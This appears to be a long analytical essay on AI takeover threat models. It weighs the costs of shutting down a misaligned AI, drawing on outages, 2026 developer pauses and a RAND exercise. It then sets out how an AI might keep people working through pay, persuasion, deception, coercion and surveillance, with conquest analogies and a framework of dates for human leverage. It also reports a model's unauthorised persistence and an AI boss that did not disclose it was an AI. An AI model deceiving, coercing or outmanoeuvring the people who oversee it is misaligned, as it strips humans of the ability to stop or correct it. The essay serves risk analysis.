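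Nobody has a record of past takeover attempts from which to estimate p, so after an alarming incident one expert might put it at one in five and another at one in 100,000. The higher estimate would justify a $1 trillion shutdown even if L were only $10 trillion, while the lower one would not justify it even if everyone's life were at stake.

Delaying a shutdown can look sensible every week until the chance to stop the AI has gone. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the alarm is real, in which case the AI will cause $10 trillion in losses unless it is stopped. A shutdown costs $1 trillion and has a 90 percent chance of working today, so acting now gains $800 billion on average. But if officials expect one more week of investigation to settle whether the alarm is real, waiting is the better choice as long as a shutdown next week would still have a more than 50 percent chance of working,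 because they might avoid paying for a false alarm. Now suppose that each week's investigation settles nothing, and that a shutdown's chance of working falls by ten percentage points a week as the AI spreads. If officials keep expecting the next week to settle the question, waiting looks better than acting every time. After four weeks, a shutdown would only break even on average.

### What outages have cost

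On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the failure directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion. The worldwide cost was presumably higher, so $10 billion is a reasonable figure for a short failure of something many organisations use.

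Cloud outages have probably cost less. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about 15 hours. The risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated that insurers would owe between $38 million and $581 million. Insurance covers only part of such losses. Parametrix expected it to cover 10 to 20 percent of the CrowdStrike losses. If the same was true of the Amazon outage, it could have cost up to about $6 billion.

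Engineers ended both outages by fixing a fault, but a shutdown aimed at a misaligned AI would have to last until people had removed the AI or found a safe replacement, which might take months. If AI did work worth 3 percent of world output, stopping all of it would lose about $300 billion a month. At 10 percent, the loss would be about $1 trillion a month. People would reduce the loss by doing some of the work in other ways, but if a payment system or power grid depended on AI, businesses that never used AI would stop too. So C grows as the economy depends more on AI, and officials need a higher p to justify a shutdown.

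### How much depends on AI now

Many organisations use AI agents, but that doesn't mean they can't work without them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, and only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them. Jackson also notes that governments, including the US government, are quickly building AI into systems ranging from office administration to national defence.

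A partial test came in June 2026, when the American government in effect switched off two of the most capable models on the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company complied by disabling both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies that had built Fable 5 into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. But Anthropic's other models stayed on, so many customers could switch to those.

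*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order within three weeks without giving its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and thought the order was unjustified. The government had acted even though Anthropic disagreed about the risk.

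This is good evidence that a government can take a leading AI product away from its users in an evening. It is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI. The order restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic kept the weights. The substitutes also came from the same developer, so they might have shared any fault in its training.

Hospitals have more experience of losing ordinary computers than of losing AI. After criminals attacked the computer systems of Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, in May 2024, staff kept records on paper for about a month and some hospitals turned ambulances away. Staff could still treat patients, but more slowly and with more risk of mistakes. A hospital that lost only its AI tools would be better off, if its records still worked and it still had enough staff to do the work the AI had been doing.

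### Who pays

The people who would lose money from a shutdown are often not the people it would protect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic reached a $2 trillion valuation on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage its AI does to others.

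Suppose a shutdown would cost the company $100 billion, cost nobody else anything, and certainly prevent a takeover that would cost the world $10 trillion. The shutdown is worthwhile for the world if the probability of a takeover without it is above 1 percent. For shareholders who count only their own $1.3 trillion loss, that probability has to be above 7.7 percent. The gap would shrink if the shareholders also expected the takeover to kill them.

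A manager has a similar problem. If she orders a shutdown over a false alarm, everyone can see the losses and knows she caused them, but if the alarm was real, nobody can show what she prevented. The losses from a shutdown don't explain every failure to act, though. OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its staff let the test continue because they misjudged the danger.

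Competition also discourages stopping, because a company or country that stops alone may fall behind. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well.

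### Rehearsing the decision

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is one of the few attempts to see how officials might handle such a decision. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

In the first round, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through systems worldwide, were taking over factories, and did not communicate.

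All four groups spent the first round arguing about who had attacked, because each answer called for a different response:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

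The participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A mistake therefore risked much more than the outage. They might lose Taiwan if they blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, or start a war with the country whose help they needed most if they blamed China for the actions of a rogue AI.

They did find some steps that a government could sensibly take without first settling who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

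A wider shutdown looked much harder. Every group doubted that the government could carry one out, and participants didn't know which systems to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy but had none. In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI, but nobody was sure how.

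Some participants in every session wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it to defend against later attacks. Two groups discussed how the public might react. Some participants thought the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The participants faced no real losses, so the exercise can't show whether officials would accept a trillion-dollar cost. It is more useful for identifying what would slow them down. The exercise was also too easy in one respect, because the organisers revealed after a week who was to blame. Real officials might not be told, and the AI might be trying to persuade them that it was someone else.

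### What the companies paused in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays to make their systems safer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. OpenAI had already paused some of its work. The table shows what each measure stopped, as of December 2026, with the June order for comparison.

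| When | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to about 1 July | Customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
| July and August | Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and some research for longer | Models already in use, and research that met the new security rules |
| Late September to 1 October | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, for 11 days | Public products, which the pause didn't cover |
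| From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on its successor, which OpenAI released on 17 November |
| November to January | Early training of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Existing models and smaller research projects |

The summer pause was the broadest that OpenAI has described in detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many jobs involving Astra, a more capable model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays"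 but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models.

The technology site tbreak pointed out that that pause covered training but not the models customers were using. The September pause was similar. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to fix security weaknesses and improve its ability to shut models down. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that agents used to attack the company's own defences had found holes in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

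On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By then, staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

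Keeping a model in the laboratory protects the public from misuse, but it does little against an AI that is trying to take over its own developer. Anthropic told reporters that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risks. It has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

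Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and said that no incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. The delay is somewhat stronger evidence of willingness to accept losses than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted without a recent scandal and its new shareholders had reason to object.

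Even so, these decisions cost little compared with switching off a system the economy relies on. A company that delays a model by six weeks loses some of its lead and some future revenue, but its customers carry on as before. Neither company turned off a widely used model because it feared the model was misaligned. The pauses therefore support the claim that developers would pay something like the lower costs in the decision rule, but they are weak evidence about whether developers would pay $1 trillion.

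The American government did not make the companies pause either. Its main agreement with them relies on them to police themselves, and Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The law he proposes would let regulators block releases, training runs and internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Without such a law, the decision to hold a model back usually falls to the company that would lose revenue by doing so.

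### Costly shutdowns that did happen

Governments have sometimes shut down large parts of the economy quickly. On 11 September 2001, about 40 minutes after the second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, American air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land. They didn't know who the hijackers were or whether there were more of them. Controllers guided about 4,500 planes to the ground, and airlines resumed flying two days later. Within two weeks, Congress approved $5 billion in payments to the airlines and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

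The decision to ground civilian flights in the United States on September 11, 2001 shows that officials can act before they know who is responsible. In other ways, it was easier than shutting down AI would be. Millions of people had seen the attacks on television, one agency controlled the airspace, and everyone knew the planes could take off again.

The lockdowns of 2020 cost far more than $1 trillion, so people will sometimes bear a cost that large. By early April, governments had told about half the world's population to stay at home. World output fell by about 3 percent that year, when economists had expected it to grow by about 3 percent. The difference was around $5 trillion, although the disease would have caused part of that loss without any lockdowns. Many governments paid workers' wages or sent people money, which made the shutdown easier to accept.

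But most governments waited to lock down until the danger from COVID-19 was plain. Britain locked down two months after Wuhan, China, and by then its infections were doubling about every three days. At that rate, a week's delay meant about five times as many infections. Even during lockdown, power stations, food shops and hospitals stayed open. If those services depended on a misaligned AI, people would have to shut them down or leave the AI running in them.

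Support for a precaution can weaken quickly. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano led European authorities to close much of their airspace for almost a week. Airlines lost about $1.7 billion, by their trade association's estimate, and ran test flights to argue that flying was safe. The authorities then replaced their ban on flying through any ash with a limit on how much was acceptable, which may well have been the right decision. An AI's owners would put the same kind of pressure on officials, with more money at stake and a danger that is harder to measure than ash.

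### Making a shutdown cheaper

Officials could disable one suspect model instead of switching everything off. Suppose that this costs $10 billion and has a 50 percent chance of stopping a takeover that would cost $10 trillion. It is worth doing if p, the probability of a takeover, is above 0.2 percent. A full shutdown that costs $1 trillion and has a 90 percent chance of working is worth doing only if p is above 11 percent.

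The smaller step also makes the larger one harder to justify. Officials who had already disabled the model would spend another $990 billion to raise the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent, which is worth it only if p is above about 25 percent. They would need to watch for signs that the first step had failed, such as the same behaviour in other models, and raise their estimate of p if they saw any.

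Organisations can lower C in advance by practising how to operate without AI. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted backups for finance, food and health care, communications that an AI couldn't compromise, and a way to contact China about a rogue AI. Jackson argues that companies and countries that can absorb AI failures may end up ahead of rivals that adopted AI sooner, because those that can absorb failures would keep more of AI's benefits. If he is right, some companies will prepare because it is profitable, and the government won't have to pay for all the preparation.

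Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, shows how much fallback methods can help. When criminals locked its computers in 2019, it refused to pay them. Workers ran many plants by hand from printed instructions, and retired employees came back to help. The attack cost the company roughly $70 million, a painful loss but far too small to ruin it.

The retired employees were useful because they had once done the work without the computers. After AI has done a job for ten years, a company may have nobody left who can do it, and the printed instructions may describe machines it no longer owns. Regular drills would slow this loss of skill. If a company worked without AI on one of its 250 working days each year, and produced 10 percent less that day, it would lose 0.04 percent of its annual output.

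## Takeovers in which people keep working

An AI that depends on people doesn't have to replace them if it can keep them working, as rulers have long done with their subjects. This is the strongest reply to the argument from dependence, because it accepts that AI may need human labour for decades.

### Ruling a workforce

The Spanish were a small minority in Peru and couldn't have mined the silver at Potosí themselves. In the 1570s their viceroy adapted an Inca system of compulsory labour and used it to send about 13,000 men a year to the mines. Spain's finances relied heavily on the silver, but the system lasted more than two centuries.

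Modern dictators have had more to fear from their colleagues than from their workers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

An AI might have fewer insiders to worry about than a totalitarian state does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. An AI that controlled weapons and surveillance systems might need miners and electricians but not soldiers. If it relied on other AI systems with different goals, it might still have to worry about them.

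An AI could keep people at work in at least five ways:

| Method | What the AI needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Money, and a person or company to sign contracts | Banks freeze the money, or the company withdraws |
| Persuasion | Frequent contact with people, and arguments they accept | The effect fades, or people hear better arguments |
| Deception | A believable employer, and work that doesn't reveal its purpose | Somebody discovers the purpose and convinces others |
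| Coercion | Surveillance, and a threat it can carry out | Workers escape, sabotage the work or get help from outside |
| Institutions that AI already runs | A trusted role in payrolls, schedules, courts or government | People take the role back while they still know how |

It could also combine them. Most workers might simply want their wages, while the AI deceived a few managers and blackmailed one minister.

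### Allies who own the building

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, describes how AI systems might use human allies. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs were no cleverer than people but would cooperate against them. He also assumed that training the first such system would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. On these assumptions, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

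That number looks high for now. If accelerators can each handle as many jobs as the rough estimates for New Carlisle suggest, all those in the world at the end of 2025 could have run about 20 to 60 million jobs at once. But Karnofsky's argument would work with far fewer copies.

He accepts that people could shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. Human allies would rent or buy it, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. The AIs could recruit these allies with lies or threats, but also with valuable inventions and a sincere promise to treat them better once AI was in charge. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and build weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them, as they do with many small countries.

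Karnofsky compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that humans would unite against the AIs in the same way. The reader argued that a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, while the sides in a civil war have competing interests, but admitted that humanity has a mixed record of uniting against global problems. The reply is also weaker if an AI rewards its allies, because that would create competing interests among people.

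### When an AI is the employer

People have already begun to work for AI agents. In 2025 the startup Andon Labs let an AI run a small shop at Anthropic's office, with human staff to restock it. In 2026 it gave an agent called Luna a credit card, a budget of $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Andon Labs says that Luna advertised for staff within five minutes. Luna interviewed candidates by phone, offered jobs to about half of them, and hired two people. Some applicants didn't realise they were talking to AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell the people it hired, at the start of their interviews, that an AI would be their only boss.

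Luna was a poor manager. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, and it wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna decided to dismiss them. Luna first recommended a warning and chose dismissal only after a leading question from Andon Labs, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop's bank balance fell to $61,186 in five months.

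An AI that struggles to run a gift shop is far from being able to run a mine, though newer models may do better. Lee hoped that people wouldn't tolerate taking orders from an AI. One of the shop's employees called working for an AI "nauseating" but told Time, "I'm here because I need work," according to Mint. One employee's reaction can't settle whether most people would tolerate it, especially since Andon Labs guarantees the pay. But many people already feel this way about human employers and still go to work.

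Agents can also hire strangers for single tasks through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED count of more than 518,000 people signed up by mid-February, or about 47 for each advertisement.

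Much less work seems to get done than those figures suggest. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that researchers could see only 83 profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 members, and that 30 people applied for a $40 post office errand but nobody completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days. Plenty of people seem willing to work for an AI, but agents aren't yet good at organising them.

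The law may slow this down a little. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so contract and labour law don't cover an AI that hires. An AI therefore usually needs a person or company to sign leases and employ people, as Andon Labs did for Luna. A government that knew which company was fronting for a misaligned AI could stop the wages by freezing the company's accounts.

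### How persuasive AI is now

The evidence on persuasion is better because researchers have tested it in large experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and humans try to persuade 6,923 people in text chats. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

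| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

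The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, which would help an AI deceive its workers.

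In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable.

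Changing someone's view of a policy is also much easier than persuading a technician to help an AI take over the world. The participants had agreed to a paid chat with a stranger and had little at stake, and the technician would have colleagues and family to talk to. But an AI that needs an official to sign one order may only need the official to stay persuaded for an afternoon. An AI that manages people can talk to them every day, and the researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

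### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that directs unskilled workers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Skilled workers would have less leverage if the AI could replace their knowledge with instructions. If a turbine mechanic with years of training went on strike, an AI that knew how to repair the turbine could hire someone else the next day and tell them which bolt to turn. Jobs that depend on practised manual skill, such as welding, would be harder to fill this way.

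The AI could also use the cameras to see who was working slowly or talking about a strike. If watching one worker took one running copy of the AI, watching ten million workers would take between a sixth and a half of all the accelerators in the world at the end of 2025. The AI would also need a way to punish people. It might control police or armed drones, but if it already ran the payroll and ticketing systems, it could do a lot by stopping someone's wages or refusing them a train ticket.

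### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force with slightly better technology and more skill at strategy and diplomacy can conquer a much larger society.

The Aztec empire had several million people when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. After the city rebelled and drove the Spanish out, Cortés gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. For the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

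Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers and then governed through puppet rulers, though the Spanish needed another forty years to secure the whole region. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers of his own. In several battles his enemies had more cannons.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks an AI might take over without new weapons or an army of robots. People with AI advisers could defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up in charge, using the humans who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't.

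Critics say that he understates the role of disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, says smallpox did as much as Spanish arms and strategy to bring down the Aztec capital. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir. By the time Pizarro captured the next emperor a few years later, the fight over the succession had become a civil war.

Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease didn't help Afonso at all. He argues that if disease had made the two empires 90 percent weaker, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spanish. But a society that loses 90 percent of its people may lose much more than 90 percent of its strength, because commanders die and crops go unharvested. So Afonso's campaign is the better precedent, but he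 captured ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

The local allies are more relevant to AI than the diseases. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also lists divisions within the two empires among the causes of their defeat. The peoples who joined Cortés had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone and couldn't have known what Spanish rule would be like. Similarly, a government at war might accept help from an AI it didn't fully trust because it was more afraid of its human enemy.

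The comparison is weaker on supplies. Spanish soldiers could eat local food, but an AI needs electricity and servers. Its allies might control these and be able to switch it off, so they would have a much better chance of stopping it than the Spaniards' allies had, if they changed their minds early enough.

### Losing control without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because both depend on people. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and carry out decisions.

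If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that still relied on people would fall behind. Strikes and boycotts would matter less because workers would be easy to replace and consumers would have less of the money. Governments might need their citizens' taxes less and so have less reason to listen to them, like governments that live on oil revenue. Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies to support people without jobs, could make this worse because people would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

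In this scenario people lose influence because nobody needs their work, which is consistent with AI Impacts' view that being needed gives people some protection. But a ruler who needs workers has to keep enough of them alive and able to work, and doesn't have to obey them.

People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output no longer reflects human values, important work may drift away from what people want. An official who signs two hundred AI-written decisions a day still has a job that the law requires someone to do, but almost no influence over the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people could take such work back in practice, whatever their formal rights.

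These scenarios depend on AI continuing to improve, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technical progress as one of their assumptions. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people for a third of their work, those people would keep a good deal of influence.

### When workers can refuse

Workers can use their leverage over a ruler if they know what they are supporting, are hard to replace, and refuse together. German workers met all three conditions in March 1920, when right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The governing Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike, and up to 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its electricity and trams, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

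Kapp had announced that he was in charge, so everyone knew whom to resist and when to start. He also had nobody else to run the ministries. An AI that gained control gradually, through contracts and software updates, wouldn't give people an obvious day to stop work.

The Dutch railway strike of 1944 was less effective. In September the Dutch government in exile called the strike by radio from London, and about 30,000 railway workers obeyed. Most stayed away until the war ended the following May, and a secret resistance fund paid many of them. But the Germans brought in their own railway staff and kept military trains running. They also stopped food shipments to the western cities for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

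The Dutch workers knew who they were opposing and acted together, but the Germans could replace the part of their work that mattered for the war. An AI might likewise need only the power lines to its own data centers, and might be able to repair those with a few thousand robots or loyal workers while everyone else went without electricity.

Knowing what their work supports isn't always enough to make people refuse to do it. Before the strike, the same railway had carried about 100,000 Jews on the way to Nazi camps, and its workers hadn't stopped the trains. By September 1944 they had an order from a government they recognised, some prospect of pay, and good reason to think the Germans were losing. People who wanted to strike against an AI might have none of these, and they might have to organise over phone networks the AI could monitor.

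### The risks of needing millions of people

An AI that depends on so many people also runs a serious risk of exposure, because secrets are hard to keep when many people know them. Suppose each person who knows about a takeover plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If ten people know, the chance that at least one talks is about 1 percent a year. If 1,000 know, it is 63 percent, and if 10,000 know, somebody will almost certainly talk.

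An AI that hired through ordinary companies might tell only ten of its ten million workers what their work is for. Secrecy becomes a serious problem if the work reveals its purpose, or if the AI has to force people to do it. The AI couldn't hide that it was coercing millions of people, so it would probably have to wait to start until it no longer feared their response.

Unwilling workers can also sabotage what they are supposed to maintain. At a 4 percent annual failure rate, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 4,000 a year without sabotage. A technician who quietly ruined one eight-accelerator server each week would add about 400, so doubling the losses would take ten such technicians. Even then, stopping the AI would take years. Sabotaging cooling or electrical equipment that thousands of servers share would do much more damage, so the AI would have to closely watch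 anyone with access to it. It could give those jobs to the workers it trusted most, but it would then depend heavily on a few people who might change their minds.

Bargaining might be easier for the AI. It could offer good wages, medical treatments or a say in how people live, and it would have a reason to keep its word while it needed the work. Karnofsky would like people and AIs to reach a compromise, but he doesn't expect one from AIs that can defeat people entirely. The peoples who fought for Cortés had treaties, but could do little when Spain broke them. Workers would therefore have to use their bargaining power while the AI still needed them, and ask for lasting protection, such as control over weapons and chip factories. An AI that expected to replace them within ten years would much rather raise their pay than give them that control.

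## Applying the questions to whole takeover scenarios

Workers who accept higher pay instead of a share of control might keep their jobs for ten years but lose their power over the AI within the first year. We therefore can't judge how long people could still stop an AI just from when machines could replace them.

### Three dates for each source

Each source of leverage has three dates. From the substitution date, the AI can replace what people supply. After the will date, the people who hold the source would refuse to use it, usually because they would lose too much by doing so. After the knowledge date, they can no longer recognise that they need to use it, or can no longer coordinate.

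People can use the source only until the earliest of these dates, and they have to start early enough for it to work. If the dates are S, W and K, and the time to effect is t, then

last useful start = min(S, W, K) − t

The time to effect is also subtracted from the will and knowledge dates, because people have to keep withholding something until the loss affects the AI. A chip embargo that takes three years to work will fail if governments drop it after one.

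People keep leverage over the AI until the latest of these starting dates, because one working source of leverage is enough. A source counts only if it could stop the AI by itself, so the substitution date for data centers is the day when copies of the AI hidden elsewhere could carry on the takeover.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They count years from the day a misaligned AI goes into use.

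| Source | Substitution date | Will date | Knowledge date | Time to effect | Last useful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8 | 4 | 6 | Days | 4 |
| New chips | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 years | 3 |
| Labour | 15 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 months | 5 |
| Large data centers | 5 | 3 | 6 | Hours | 3 |

In this example, cloud companies refuse after year 3 to close their data centers because the AI has become their best customer. Utilities would still be willing to cut the power until the end of year 4. A strike remains an option the longest, and it could stop the AI if people began it by the end of year 5.

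If every substitution date in the table were twice as late, the last column would stay the same. Optimists usually compare only the substitution dates, which make people seem safe until year 15, when the AI can do without workers. Lee's doubts about robots and AI Impacts' points about chip factories are mostly arguments for moving these dates later.

The optimist would be right if people stayed willing to stop the AI and well informed about it for longer than it needed them. That might be true of an AI that few businesses relied on and that its developers watched closely. But the optimist has to argue for this separately, and evidence about robots doesn't help establish it.

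Using a single best guess for each date also makes a source look more durable than it is. Suppose each of a source's three dates is equally likely, independently, to fall in year 4 or year 8. Each date then averages year 6, but the source lasts until year 8 only if all three dates are late, which has a one in eight chance. Otherwise it ends in year 4, so on average it lasts until year 4.5.

### When one failure ends every source

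One government may control all four sources, although the table treats them as if separate people held them. It may be able to order a utility to cut the power, ban chip exports, close data centers and decide whether a strike is legal. Suppose the AI convinces such a government at the end of year 2 that there is no danger. Every knowledge date then becomes 2. The government could have cut the power or closed the data centers until then, but a strike would have had to start by year 1.5, and a chip embargo a year before the AI went into use. Human leverage as a whole ends in year 2, before the AI has replaced any workers, instead of in year 5.

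Having several sources gives people much less protection when they can fail together. If four sources each have a 50 percent chance of still working in year 3, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one still works is 94 percent. If the same failure would disable all of them, the chance is 50 percent. A fifth source would raise the first figure to 97 percent but leave the second at 50 percent.

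Five companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so a government could shut most of it down with orders to those companies. But a mistake shared by all five would prevent most of that shutdown.

People in different institutions might share a mistake because they take advice from the same AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their few smartest systems, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. A utility manager, a trade minister and the head of a cloud company might each ask the same AI whether an alarm was real, and mistake its answers for three independent opinions.

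Spreading control among more people helps if any one of them can act alone. A utility with its own legal authority and experts could cut the power to a data center even if the national government had been fooled. But spreading control hurts if everyone has to act together, as in a chip embargo, because a single holdout can keep supplying the AI.

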